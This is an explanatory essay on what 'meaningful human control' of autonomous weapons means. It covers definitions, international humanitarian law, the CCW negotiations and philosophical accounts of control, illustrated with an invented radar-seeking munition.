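# What human control of a weapon means, and what must be controlled

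## Autonomous weapons and the demand for human control

An autonomous weapon system can, once activated, identify, select and engage targets without a human operator intervening in those tasks. To "engage" a target is to attack it, usually by firing at it or flying into it. Diplomatic texts often call these weapons "lethal autonomous weapon systems", or LAWS. Since about 2010, scientists, campaigners and governments have debated how to keep them under human control. Most agree that people must keep control, but there is much less agreement on what people must control.

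### What makes a weapon autonomous

The definition of an autonomous weapon depends on what the weapon does after someone switches it on, not on its shape or how sophisticated its software is. Many armed drones fall outside the definition because a remote pilot picks the target and releases the missile. Some autonomous weapons use no artificial intelligence, as the Turkish news outlet Anews pointed out in November 2026.

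Several weapons that fit the description have been in service for years. The Phalanx is a rapid-firing gun that protects warships against missiles. Its radar detects an approaching object, its computer checks the object's speed and course, and in automatic mode the gun fires without anyone pressing a trigger. The Harpy is a loitering munition, an explosive drone that circles over an area until its sensor picks up a target. It detects radar emissions and dives onto their source. An encapsulated torpedo mine sits under water until its sensors detect a passing submarine, then releases a torpedo at it. *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), a paper from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), lists the Harpy and the torpedo mine as mobile weapons that operate without human approval of the specific target.

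*Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), a US Department of Defense directive, gives an early official definition. It counts a weapon as autonomous if, after activation, the weapon can pick out and attack targets with no further action by a "human operator". The class also covers "human-supervised" weapons, which an operator watches and can stop. A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only targets that an operator has selected. Homing missiles that lock on after launch count as semi-autonomous if crews use them in ways that maximize the likelihood that only the chosen target is in the seeker's view.

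So the label may depend on how people use a weapon as well as on its hardware. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 article, notes that some weapons can now operate fully autonomously and that only doctrine and policy keep them in the semi-autonomous class. The directive also excludes mines, so the policy doesn't cover the torpedo mine even though that weapon meets the definition.

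The United States has since revised the directive once. According to Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023), the new version kept the definition but dropped the word "human" before "operator". This changes little as long as an operator is a person, as the 2012 glossary defines it. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered another revision within 90 days.

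Other bodies define the class in much the same way. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in armed conflict*, a position paper of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), describes autonomous weapons as those with autonomy in their "critical functions" of selecting and attacking targets. Diplomats have been working on a definition in the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons (GGE on LAWS), which decides by consensus. The group meets under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts mines, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and some other weapons. The group's December 2025 draft, *Rolling text*, covers systems that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening. The draft specifies that a system stays in the class even if a human operator sets the parameters of the target. Without that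 clarification the class would be close to empty, since somebody always tells the weapon in general terms what to attack.

### Why control became a question

With most older weapons, the person who uses the weapon also picks the target. A soldier aims a rifle at someone, and a bomber crew drops its bombs on a particular bridge. The shot may miss or the bombs may hit the wrong building, but there is little doubt about who chose the target. Machines have long served in war, but people have always dictated how to use them, according to *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), a memorandum by the campaigning organisation Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic (IHRC).

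With an autonomous weapon, a person and a machine each make part of the choice of target. Before launch, a person chooses a kind of target, an area and a time period. After launch, sensors and software compare the objects they encounter with a target profile, the set of sensed features that makes the weapon treat something as a target. The user may therefore not know exactly which object the weapon will strike, or when or where. This makes it unclear whether the person who launched the weapon controlled what happened.

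This also applies to mines, an older weapon that states did worry about. The Hague Convention VIII of 1907 allowed unanchored contact mines only if they became harmless within an hour of leaving the control of the person who laid them. UNIDIR cites that convention and later limits on the active life of remotely delivered anti-personnel mines as precedents for controlling a weapon by limiting how long it can operate.

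Guns like the Phalanx met with little objection, and UNIDIR suggested finding out why. *Killer Robots* (2013), a paper by the British non-governmental organisation Article 36, gives one answer. Those who defend such systems as lawful argue that the operator both understands what the sensor reacts to and controls where and for how long it is active. A ship's gun switched on at sea during a missile attack will encounter few other things that resemble a missile. The argument is weaker for a weapon that travels over land for hours. UNIDIR, drawing on the American analyst Paul Scharre, observed that few countries had deployed mobile weapons like the Harpy, although the technology was fairly accessible.

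### The legal rules and the targeting process

Much of the case for human control rests on international humanitarian law (IHL), the law that governs conduct in armed conflict. Most of its targeting rules apply to an "attack", meaning an act of violence against the adversary, in offence or defence. Three of these rules recur in debates about autonomous weapons.

Distinction requires the parties to a conflict to tell combatants from civilians and military objectives from civilian objects, and to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives.

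The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the anticipated military advantage, but it contains no formula for comparing the two. The organisation Article 36 stresses that nobody can explain at what point harm becomes excessive, and that deciding this takes a moral judgement. Legal scholars and state institutions disagree even about which factors to count as harm or advantage.

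Article 57 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions sets out the precautions required of those who plan or decide upon an attack. They must take constant care to spare civilians, do everything feasible to verify the target, choose means and methods that keep civilian harm low, and cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive.

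Armed forces apply these rules during the targeting process. Commanders set objectives. Intelligence staff collect information about the enemy and the area and use it to propose targets. Planners and lawyers then check that a target is lawful, estimate the likely harm to civilians and match a weapon to the target. Someone with the authority orders the strike, and staff later assess its effects. UNIDIR noted that "control" in military terms covers many of these steps, from collecting intelligence to the decision to attack, and asked whether people need the same degree of control at each of them. An autonomous weapon makes the final identification of the target after launch, when there may be no human watching, whereas staff would otherwise complete this step before anyone ordered the strike.

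### Where the demand came from

Academics were the first to organise over concerns about these weapons. In September 2009 Jürgen Altmann, Peter Asaro, Noel Sharkey and Rob Sparrow founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC) in Sheffield. ICRAC's *Mission Statement* (2009) called for discussion of arms control for military robots and said that machines should not be allowed to decide to kill people.

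A year later ICRAC convened a workshop of experts in Berlin, which produced a longer text, the Berlin Statement. Its signatories warned that people could lose control of three things: the conduct of war, the use of lethal force and efforts to maintain security. According to a note to the statement, they wanted to keep machines from deciding to kill or use lethal force against a person, to use injurious or incapacitating force, to start combat between military units, or to start a war. They also conceded that a treaty might make exceptions where automation was long customary or where people needed protection from an immediate threat. These exceptions would probably have covered the Phalanx.

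The Berlin Statement passed by majority vote, not by consensus. Participants disagreed about both the wording and the underlying questions of ethics, policy and political strategy, and some could not vote because of their institutional affiliations.

Government policy followed two years later, when the Department of Defense issued its directive on autonomy in weapon systems on 21 November 2012. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013) describes it as the first policy announcement by any country on fully autonomous weapons, and notes that it came two days after the organisation and the Harvard clinic published their own report. The directive did not ban such weapons. It allowed human-supervised systems to defend manned bases and vehicles locally against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they did not select humans as targets. Most other autonomous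 weapons that apply lethal force needed approval from three senior officials, once before development and again before fielding. The directive's general standard was "human judgment" over the use of force, although its definition of semi-autonomous weapons also includes the phrase "human control".

The phrase that came to dominate the debate arose from an argument about British policy. A 2011 doctrine note from the UK Ministry of Defence considered an unmanned aircraft that looks for a type of target and reports back to a supervisor. According to the note, letting the aircraft fire on the basis of its own sensors would be "only a small technical step", and would be entirely legal if the system could properly assess the principles of IHL. Yet in March 2013 a defence minister, Lord Astor of Hever, told the House of Lords that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control".

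Article 36 welcomed the minister's promise but argued in April 2013 that it was too vague to mean much. Nobody expects a weapon to operate unless a human has set at least some parameters of its mission. If setting parameters counted as human control, the promise would exclude no autonomous weapon. The organisation therefore asked the government to commit to "meaningful human control over individual attacks", and outlined the information, action and accountability such control would require. "Meaningful" sets a minimum quality of control, and "individual attacks" specifies what must be controlled.

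The paper appeared on the day the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition, launched in London. Campaigners had not yet settled on a vocabulary. That year, Human Rights Watch wrote that fully autonomous weapons did not yet exist. Article 36's *Campaigners say UK rejection of killer robots is not yet watertight* (2013), a press release for the launch, stated that forces already deployed systems in which the weapon makes the final choice of target. It reserved the term "fully autonomous" for systems that would have greater autonomy of movement and operation.

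*Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a 2016 briefing paper by Heather Roff and Article 36's Richard Moyes, traces the demand to two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control. The second is that a person who presses a "fire" button whenever a computer prompts it, without knowing what is going on, does not really exercise control. These premises rule out the two extremes but leave open a wide range of arrangements between them. Roff and Moyes accept this, and treat the word "meaningful" mainly as a sign that governments still have to define the control they want.

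### Control over what?

The phrase spread quickly. At the first CCW meeting of experts on the subject, in May 2014, many states welcomed it as a basis for discussion. But as people took it up, they tended to leave off the ending. UNIDIR noticed this the same year and put the problem as a phrase with a blank at the end: meaningful human control over what? It listed three ways in which people were filling the blank:

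- over weapon systems
- over the critical functions of autonomous weapons, which the Red Cross then described as acquiring, tracking, selecting and attacking targets
- over individual attacks

UNIDIR allowed that each of these, and others it did not list, could be valid. But it warned that those who use the phrase must be "explicit about the object of control", both to clarify their own thinking and to avoid misunderstanding one another. Its list omits the Berlin Statement's three objects and the American directive's "use of force".

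UNIDIR was less concerned about the word "meaningful", and suggested that it may need no precise definition because treaties also leave terms such as "unnecessary suffering" undefined. That seems right when states agree on a standard but not on how strict it is, since they can work out the difference case by case. But if one state means control over a device and another means control over each attack, they have not agreed on a standard, and a text that both can sign may hide this from them. Roff and Moyes were still asking in 2016 whether the requirement applies to the technology or to the wider situation in which people use it. The CCW talks had not settled this question a decade later, when states extended the expert group's mandate to 2027 and 2028.

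An invented case shows why the answer matters. A commander wants to destroy enemy air-defence radars but does not know where they are. She launches a single radar-seeking munition, similar to the Harpy, to search a 10 km by 10 km box for two hours. Its target profile is the emissions typical of the enemy's air-defence radars. If its sensor detects a match inside the box within the two hours, the munition dives onto the source. In one version, the munition has an abort link, a radio connection that lets an operator call off the strike, while in the other it has no such link and nobody can intervene after launch.

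Both versions involve an autonomous weapon under the American definition and the CCW draft. The abort link makes the munition "human-supervised", and it remains autonomous although the commander chose the target profile. She decided what kind of object it may attack, within which 100 square kilometres and during which 120 minutes. Suppose a mobile radar drives into that area an hour and a half after launch and switches on beside a block of flats. Someone who asks for control over the weapon system might be satisfied, at least if the abort link works, because the commander knew her weapon and set its limits. Someone who asks for control over the selection of targets has reason to object, because she made no choice about that radar or that street. Someone who asks for control over the attack will first want to know whether the attack began at launch or when the munition found the radar.

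## What it is to control something

The commander who launched the radar-seeking munition knew her weapon, chose its target profile and set its limits. Whether she controlled what happened after a mobile radar drove into the box depends partly on what "control" means. Philosophers and engineers have studied control in people and machines, and their accounts help show how much the phrase "under human control" leaves unspecified.

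### Five questions about control

In *The Contours of Control*, the philosopher Joshua Shepherd argues that people exercise control when they bring their behaviour into line with a plan they intend to carry out, and that the closer the match, the more control they exercise. But a single match is weak evidence of control. Shepherd imagines Frankie, a hopeless baseball player who shuts his eyes, swings wildly and hits a home run. Frankie did what he intended to do, but he would probably have failed if the ball had come in an inch higher or one mile an hour faster.

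Shepherd therefore measures control as a success rate. He holds a person's intention fixed, varies the circumstances and asks how often the person succeeds. In one of his examples, Bill aims a dart at the bullseye in 100 different circumstances. He hits it 11 times, lands within an inch of it 46 times and within five inches 82 times. So Bill's degree of control is 0.11, 0.46 or 0.82, depending on what counts as success. All three figures might drop if he played in an unfamiliar pub with someone else's darts. Shepherd doubts that talk of a person's "total" control refers to anything precise.

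The same applies to weapons. "The commander controls the munition" becomes a definite claim only when the speaker has answered five questions:

- Who has control? It might be the commander, an operator at a screen, the engineers who wrote the software, or several of them together.
- What do they control? The munition is one thing, and its choice of target or the damage it does is another.
- In which respects? A tram driver controls the tram's speed but not its route.
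- Over what range of circumstances? A cyclist who steers well on a dry road may have no control on ice.
- When? An archer controls the direction of the arrow until she lets go of the string.

Until she launches the munition that has no abort link, the commander controls where it will search, at least in ordinary weather. But it would be false to say that for the two hours after launch she controls which emitter it strikes, whatever turns up in the box. One official could say she is in control, meaning the first claim, and another could deny it, meaning the second, without the two really disagreeing.

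### Open loops, closed loops and requisite variety

Engineers distinguish open-loop from closed-loop control. An open-loop controller acts on a setting fixed in advance and does not measure the result. A toaster with a timer heats for two minutes whether the bread is fresh or frozen. A closed-loop controller measures the result, compares it with a goal and corrects the difference, as a thermostat does when it switches the heating on and off.

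The munition contains a closed loop. As it dives, its seeker measures the direction of the radar emissions and its fins correct the course. But if there is no abort link, the commander's control is open-loop from launch, because nothing she learns afterwards can change what the munition does. This is easy to overlook because the weapon constantly responds to its surroundings.

The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby described a limit on what any controller can achieve, which he called the law of requisite variety. "Variety" is the number of different states something can be in, or the logarithm of that number. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, a web article from the Principia Cybernetica project, gives the law in logarithmic form:

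V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K

Here V(D) is the variety of the disturbances, and V(R) is the variety of the controller's responses. K is buffering, which dampens disturbances passively, as the walls of a house dampen changes in temperature. V(E) is the variety that remains in whatever the controller is meant to keep steady. Suppose there are four possible disturbances (2 bits), two possible responses (1 bit) and no buffering. Then at least 1 bit of variety remains, so the result will vary between at least two states, although the controller's goal is a single state.

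The reasoning behind the law is that a controller who gives the same response to two different disturbances will get two different results. This assumes every disturbance needs its own response, but in practice one response often deals with several. A commander who only wants to allow or prevent a strike can manage with two responses. But once she has launched a munition that has no abort link, she can only wait.

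### Direct and indirect control

The law suggests that people can gain control by adding responses or reducing disturbances. Direct control, which people exercise while the weapon operates by steering it or by approving or aborting its attacks, adds responses. People exercise indirect control beforehand, through design, target profiles and limits on area, time or number of engagements. Much of it reduces disturbances by limiting what the weapon can encounter. A munition that searches 100 square kilometres for two hours will probably come across fewer kinds of emitter than one that roams over a whole country for a day. Designers can also build responses into the machine, for instance by making it break off its dive if the emissions stop.

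Indirect control is still control, even when a machine does the last part of the work. People often control one thing by means of another. The pseudonymous writer tsvibt (2022), on the AI safety research website Alignment Forum, calls this the transmission of control: X controls Z by controlling how Y controls Z. A rider gets over a fence by controlling how the horse jumps. In the same way, the commander can control a strike by controlling how the munition searches and what it dives at.

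Indirect control requires the commander to control how the munition behaves in the circumstances that actually arise. If it meets a situation that nobody provided for, she does not control what it does. Indirect control also fixes her intention before launch. If she changes her mind an hour after launch, the limits she set earlier will not reflect her new intention.

### Counting matches between intention and outcome

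The following count is only an illustration, with invented cases that all have equal weight. Suppose the commander may have either of two intentions. "Strike" means that she wants the munition to destroy the enemy radar, and "hold" means that she wants it to hit nothing. There are four possible circumstances:

- the enemy radar stands alone
- a civilian emitter with similar signals is there in its place
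- the radar's crew is surrendering
- the radar stands alone, but the enemy is jamming the abort link

Two intentions in four circumstances make eight cases. The table lists the intentions that the outcome would match in each circumstance.

| | Radar alone | Civilian emitter | Crew surrendering | Link jammed | Matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before launch | strike, hold | hold | strike, hold | strike, hold | 7 of 8 |
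| After launch, with abort link | strike, hold | hold | strike, hold | strike | 6 of 8 |
| After launch, without abort link | strike | none | strike | strike | 3 of 8 |

Before launch, the commander can hold fire by not launching. She can also strike wherever there is an enemy radar, so she fails only when she wants to destroy a radar and there is only a civilian emitter. After launch, an abort link still lets her hold fire unless the enemy jams it. Without a link, the munition attacks regardless of what she now wants. She gets what she wants in three cases, but only because she still happens to want the strike.

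The intention to strike succeeds in three of the four circumstances in every row, so an engineer who tested only whether the munition destroys radars when the commander wants it to would find no difference between the rows. That would be a test of reliability, which fixes the intention and varies the circumstances. A test of control must vary the intention as well. The rows differ only in "hold", which succeeds in all four circumstances before launch, three with the link and none without it. Each of Shepherd's success rates concerns a single intention, so his account would also require measuring control over holding separately.

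The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza draw a related distinction in their 1998 book on responsibility. Regulative control is the power to bring about either of two alternatives. Guidance control requires only that an action come from the person's own way of deciding, and that this way of deciding respond reasonably well to reasons. Suppose a learner driver turns right in a car with dual controls, and her instructor would have turned it right if she had tried anything else. She had guidance control of the car but not regulative control, because she could not have made it go left. Fischer and Ravizza argue that guidance control is enough for moral responsibility. Other writers have since used responsiveness to reasons as a standard for whole systems of people and machines.

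On this account, a commander can have guidance control over the launch, and be responsible for it, even though she has no regulative control over the strike once the munition is in the air. An abort link gives her some regulative control during the flight, so people who insist on one want more than Fischer and Ravizza require for responsibility.

The count depends on the choice of cases. If the enemy jammed the link in all four circumstances, the version with a link would fall from six matches to three, the same as the version without one. The count also doesn't measure whether an intention is good. If the commander wants to strike a surrendering crew and the munition does so, the outcome matches her intention, although IHL forbids attacks on people who have surrendered.

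### What is easily mistaken for control

A person can cause an outcome, predict it, watch it happen, have authority over it or be responsible for it without controlling it. People often infer control from any one of these.

The difference between controlling an outcome and causing it is clearest when an intention succeeds by accident. Shepherd retells a case from the philosopher Donald Davidson in which Jones tries to shoot a man and misses badly, but the noise of the rifle frightens a herd of pigs, which trample the man to death. Jones caused the death he intended without controlling how it came about. Shepherd and Di Nucci both accept that control takes more than causing the outcome one wants, but they disagree about what such cases mean for causal theories of action. *Action, Deviance, and Guidance* (Di Nucci 2013) concludes that philosophers should stop trying to save those theories and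 start from control instead. Shepherd thinks that an account of control can repair them, because it can distinguish the causal routes that normally lead to success from freak ones.

A person can cause something without controlling it, even when everything goes to plan. In *Autonomy, Consciousness, and Freedom*, a lecture on free will, Dennett (2019) illustrates the difference between causing and controlling with ballistic trajectories and remote control. Someone who throws a stone causes its flight but cannot correct it after letting go, whereas the pilot of a model aircraft can correct its course until it lands.

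Prediction helps with control but isn't enough for it, since an astronomer can predict an eclipse to the second without having any control over it. Before launch, the commander can match the outcome to her intention only as far as she can foresee what the munition will do. Roff and Moyes list predictable technology among the things that enhance control, but add that predictable outcomes also depend on understanding or controlling the place where people use it.

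An operator can supervise a weapon without controlling it. If the enemy jams the channel that carries the operator's commands but not the one that carries the video, the operator can watch the whole attack but cannot affect it. People in the debate often classify weapons by whether a human is "in", "on" or "out of" the loop. Kakko (2022), in *Meaningful Human Control as an Exceptional Concept*, describes the human on the loop as an overseer who can interrupt the machine if necessary. The term therefore covers both overseeing the machine and being able to interrupt it, and an operator who loses the ability to interrupt may still be overseeing.

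A colonel whose troops have stopped obeying him still has authority over them, but he no longer controls what they do. This difference matters in international criminal law. As Roff and Moyes explain, commanders are liable for failing to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes only if they had "effective control" over those subordinates, not just a higher rank.

A man who gets drunk, drives off and passes out at the wheel has no control over the car when it crashes, but he is responsible for the crash because of what he did while he still had control. The law can go further and hold people liable for things they never controlled. Roff and Moyes call this strict liability, and mention it as one possible way to hold commanders to account for autonomous weapons. Such a rule would ensure that somebody answered for a bad strike, and it might make commanders more careful about what they launch,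 but it would not by itself give anyone the power to prevent a bad strike.

### Is it enough that people wrote the software?

One argument holds that autonomous weapons are under human control whether or not anyone can intervene. The legal scholar Tim McFarland put it forward in a post on a blog of the ICRC, following a roundtable in March 2018. The post gives his own views, not the organisation's. Laid out in steps, the argument runs as follows:

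1. A weapon gets its autonomy from a control system, a computer that takes in information from sensors and operators, processes it and sends instructions to the weapon.
2. People write the software that runs on this computer. They thereby define the process by which the weapon selects and attacks targets, even if a person would have gone about it differently.
3. Barring malfunctions, the software determines everything the weapon does. This includes software that learns, because people also write the procedure by which it learns.
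4. A computer is an inanimate object and cannot make decisions in the way a person does, so nobody has ceded a decision to it.
5. Autonomous control is therefore human control, whether or not anyone can oversee the weapon or intervene in real time.

McFarland argues against the idea that an autonomous weapon takes over from its operators. In his view, choosing between an ordinary weapon and an autonomous one means choosing between a decision someone makes "live" and a decision process people specified earlier. He accepts that the human decision may change. Operators might still pick individual targets, or they might make only broader decisions, closer to setting a policy, and leave the individual targets to the software.

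This is a useful correction to talk of machines that "decide to kill". The radar munition has no purposes of its own, and the commander cannot shift the blame onto it. But the step from the third point to the conclusion is weak. If people wrote the software that determines what the weapon does, they are among the causes of its behaviour. Control also requires that this behaviour match somebody's intention over some range of circumstances, and the argument does not establish whose intention or what range.

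Suppose the programmers never considered that a civilian weather radar might send out pulses like those of an air-defence radar. When the munition detects a weather radar, it attacks as programmed, although nobody who wrote the software intended that. A reader of McFarland's post objected that a weapon can carry out human control only within a limited range of situations, and only if all goes as planned. McFarland replied that whether control is meaningful depends on the combined effect of live inputs from an operator, instructions in the software and any other means. That seems right, but it makes the software one contribution to human control, which may not be enough, whereas the original argument treated the software as control already.

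Software that learns raises a further difficulty, because its programmers may not know what it has learned. Elke Schwarz, in *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*, quotes a programmer of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing system, who explained that his team created only the data sets and the training algorithms, and that the moves were "out of our hands". Schwarz also describes a neural network that researchers trained to tell wolves from dogs. It relied on the background of the pictures, because wolves tended to appear on snow and dogs on grass. In a similar and often repeated story, which may be apocryphal, a network trained to find camouflaged tanks learned to tell cloudy skies from sunny ones instead. It did well on the researchers' photographs but failed outside the laboratory.

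Another reader asked McFarland how programmers could control what a machine learns after they have finished with it. McFarland answered that developers would have to limit the range of behaviour a weapon could learn and verify that everything within that range was acceptable. He left open whether they would need to anticipate every change, and whether a weapon would need a new legal review each time it learned something significant.

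This answer has some force, because a programmer can control a system in one respect without controlling it in another. AlphaGo's developers did not choose its moves, but they could make sure that it played by the rules of Go. For a weapon, it matters which aspects of its behavior the developers leave it to learn. The commander loses little if the munition learns for itself how to fly through gusty wind, but she may lose control over what it attacks if it learns for itself which signals count as an enemy radar. The wolf example suggests that developers could miss this in testing, because a system that has learned the wrong feature can still give the right answers as long as the test resembles the training data.

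"Human control" can refer to control by the programmer or by the commander, and their intentions can differ. The programmer may have settled years earlier which pulse patterns the munition attacks. The commander wants to destroy particular radars in a particular war, and may want to spare a crew that surrenders. The software can therefore do what the programmer intended without doing what the commander intends. In the count above, the commander's matches after launch drop from six to three when she has no abort link. The same people could have written the same software for both versions of the munition, so who wrote it cannot explain the drop.

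McFarland's definition of *meaningful* human control is better because it refers to the right person, the commander. He defines it as using whatever measures are necessary, human or technical, to ensure that an operation follows the commander's intent and respects legal and ethical constraints. These measures will include a human in or on the loop in some cases but not others. The standard is demanding because it permits autonomous systems only as far as people can show that they operate within that intent and those constraints. It is also very different from the claim that autonomous control is human control, which by itself would exclude no weapon that runs on software. Article 36 had made the same complaint about counting the setting of parameters as control.

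### Nominal and effective control

The opposite mistake is to assume that a person has control because the system needs that person to press something. One of Roff and Moyes's premises is that most people reject force without any human control. That premise alone would allow an arrangement in which a person only presses a button, but they add that pressing "fire" without knowing what is going on is not really control.

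One premise is a claim about what most people think, and someone could reject it by disputing the evidence or by denying that public opinion settles the matter. The other is a claim about what control is, so it needs a different sort of support.

Kakko describes a person sitting in a box with a screen that shows suggestions for action, to which the person answers "yes" or "no". Nothing in the box gives any reason to doubt the machine, so the person agrees with its suggestions. Kakko grants that this is human control but denies that it is meaningful. The usual terms for the difference are nominal and effective control. Control is nominal if the procedure gives a person a formal say but that person's judgement makes no difference to what happens. It is effective if the person would think to say "no" when there was good reason to, and saying it would stop the attack.

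Requisite variety helps to explain why the person in the box lacks effective control. The button offers two responses, but someone who presses "yes" every time uses only one, so the outcome varies with the circumstances exactly as it would if nobody were there.

The radar example shows what information adds. Jamming aside, suppose the commander wants to strike the radar if its crew is still fighting and otherwise to hit nothing. If the abort link also sends back a clear picture, she can get what she wants in all three remaining circumstances. Without a picture, she must treat all three alike. If she lets the munition run, she gets the right result only when the radar stands alone. If she always aborts, she gets the right result in the other two circumstances but never destroys a radar, so launching achieves nothing. The abort link has the same power in both versions, with six matches out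 of eight by the earlier count, but without a picture she has no basis for deciding when to use it.

Good information may not be enough if people do not use it. Schwarz reports that automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's output and not look for evidence against it, is especially strong when time is short. Drawing on a briefing paper by Noel Sharkey, she explains this bias by the difference between deliberate reasoning, which is slow and takes effort, and automatic reasoning, which is quick and tends to ignore ambiguity and missing evidence. Operators are less likely to deliberate when a system is faster and more autonomous.

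Any account that treats control purely as a match between intention and outcome has trouble when the technology also shapes the intention. Suppose a screen displays a target, the operator therefore intends to strike it, and the weapon does. The outcome matches the intention every time, but the computer's output has produced both. Schwarz objects on similar grounds to the view that technologies are merely tools for their users' purposes, since they also shape what users see, want and consider possible. Using Fischer and Ravizza's account, she argues that control over lethal action is morally meaningful only if the decision is the person's own, free of undue influence, and the person knows enough to foresee the likely results.

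A person can rely on a computer and still have control. Pilots rely on instruments that they cannot check by eye, and they are usually right to do so. Control depends on whether the operator could notice that something was wrong and would then act differently. This takes knowledge, which Roff and Moyes say should cover the outcome sought, the technology and the context in which the technology will work. They also require timely human action and a capacity for timely intervention. These requirements are surprisingly permissive, because "timely" may mean anything from picoseconds to days, and another system or process may do the intervening. An automatic cut-out that works in picoseconds may well make a weapon safer, but it gives the operator no new opportunity to decide anything.

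Kakko considers a harder case, in which the person in the box is right 99 times out of 100 and a machine does equally well. The person then adds nothing to the accuracy of the decisions. Kakko argues that a human must still be in or on the loop so that someone is legally and ethically responsible for the one mistake. But if the person could not recognise that mistake, this holds them responsible for an error they could not have prevented. A better reason to keep a person there is that circumstances or intentions may change, and the person may be able to respond in a way that nobody specified in advance. This reason applies only if the person has enough information and time.

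Several people can share the understanding that control requires. An artillery gunner who fires at map coordinates may know nothing about the target, but the battery can still control its fire effectively if an observer sees the target and can call a halt. Roff and Moyes likewise expect different people to act at different points, some maintaining the weapon and others gathering information about the place where it will be used. But if the gunner, the observer and their commander all rely on the same computer's identification of the target, involving several people does little to improve control.

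## Control and judgement

Judgement is a person's assessment of what the law and the situation require, and control is the power to make that assessment take effect. To call off a strike, for example, someone has to recognise that the law or the situation requires it, and someone has to be able to stop the weapon. A person usually has both judgement and control, but can have either without the other.

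Suppose the commander has launched the radar-seeking munition that has no abort link. Half an hour later, a reconnaissance drone shows her the radar's crew standing beside it with a white flag. She knows that IHL forbids attacks on people who have surrendered. Her judgement is sound, but she has no control over the strike. Now suppose the munition has a working link and sends back a clear picture, but the operator has standing orders to let every munition run and obeys them without looking at the screen. He could stop the strike, but nobody is assessing whether he should.

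The operator also lacks effective control, because he would not say "no" when there was good reason to. Effective control therefore includes some judgement. The distinction between judgement and control matters most when time passes between a decision and its effects. A commander may judge correctly at launch, but the facts may change before the munition finds a target.

### The American preference for "judgment"

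The United States bases its policy on judgement. The Department of Defense's 2012 directive on autonomy in weapon systems, Directive 3000.09, requires designers to make these systems so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The 2023 version kept this standard.

In a 2018 working paper for the CCW expert group, the United States explained why it preferred this wording to "meaningful human control". An operator might control every aspect of a weapon but exercise hardly any judgement because he approves each strike by reflex. Automation can also carry out a commander's intention more accurately than manual control, as when a guided missile corrects its own course. The word "appropriate" sets no fixed level because the right amount of human involvement varies with the weapon, the task and the circumstances.

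The example of the reflexive operator shows that manual control is not enough, but it doesn't show that judgement alone is enough. A commander who thinks hard and then launches the munition without a link has exercised judgement over the use of force, whatever happens during the next two hours. The directive also requires weapons to complete their engagements within a time frame and area that match the intentions of commanders and operators, or else to break off or seek further input from an operator. These are requirements of control, much of it indirect, although the general standard does not use the word "control".

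Norway argued for the word "control" at the expert group's session on 1 September 2026, according to a machine-made transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). It said the word helps to keep people central to the use of force as machines take over tasks that people used to do. In Norway's view, people must still interpret the law, apply it to the facts, and be able to apply the results to the weapon so that it operates in line with the intentions and judgements of the chain of command. Applying the law to the facts is judgement, so Norway's case for control is also a case for judgement.

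Delegations cited accountability in arguing for both "control" and "judgement". Panama wanted to keep human control in the text because it helps establish who is legally responsible if an operation leads to a war crime. Sri Lanka wanted the text to put human judgement first because criminal liability depends on what a person intended and knew, and purely technical control is little evidence of either.

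A state's choice of word is also a poor guide to how strict a rule it wants. The following week, at a meeting to prepare the CCW's review conference, Russia said human control was important for compliance with IHL. But it wanted each state to choose its own forms of control, and saw no convincing case for new restrictions, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, another transcript. China called human control the core of the matter but objected to draft language about limiting how long and how widely a weapon operates. The United States, which prefers "judgment", listed three measures it considers always necessary under the IHL rules on attacks: a responsible chain of command, an assessment of the weapon's anticipated effects, and steps to limit civilian harm.

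### How the wording changed

The draft before the GGE on LAWS in December 2025 called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" to ensure that the use and effects of these weapons comply with international law. It then listed measures, including a chain of command in which a person assesses the legal obligations. At a 2025 session, some participants argued that the phrase needed more specific obligations to give it substance. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, a campaigners' record of the talks, the organisation Article 36 replied that the draft was already doing this, because it spelled out what the phrase covers and did not impose it as a blanket obligation.

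Some states already saw the phrase as a retreat from "meaningful human control", the term from which Belgium recalled that many delegations, including its own, had started. The UN disarmament office's list of side events for the September 2026 session (UNODA, 2026) includes one on human control whose title ends with 'the Retreat from "Meaningful"'. Not all campaigners insisted on the word "meaningful". Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) asked for an explicit ban on systems that inherently lack meaningful human control "or context-appropriate human judgment and control", and added that the characterization mattered more than the term.

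The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, circulated a draft final report on 7 July 2026, which stated that human judgement and control did not necessarily mean constant direct control. By 1 September, he had suggested rewording the paragraph, with "control and human judgment" in place of "human judgment and control". The new version added that people exercise such control "directly or indirectly, provided they determine" from the attack's anticipated effects that the weapon's use will comply with the applicable law.

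Israel, the United Kingdom and Japan supported the reversal, for somewhat different reasons. Israel feared that readers would treat "human judgment and control" as a single concept and infer that people must control the weapon continuously while it operates. In its view, people can exercise judgement through design, operating limits, mission planning and the decision to activate the weapon, without supervising every stage.

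The UK argued that states control their forces and equipment in many ways, and that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls that compliance with IHL may require. It considered it critical that people make the legal judgements, which then take effect through "measures of control". Japan supported the UK's proposal to state this link between judgements and measures of control in the text, and noted others' concern that a legal judgement alone is not sufficient.

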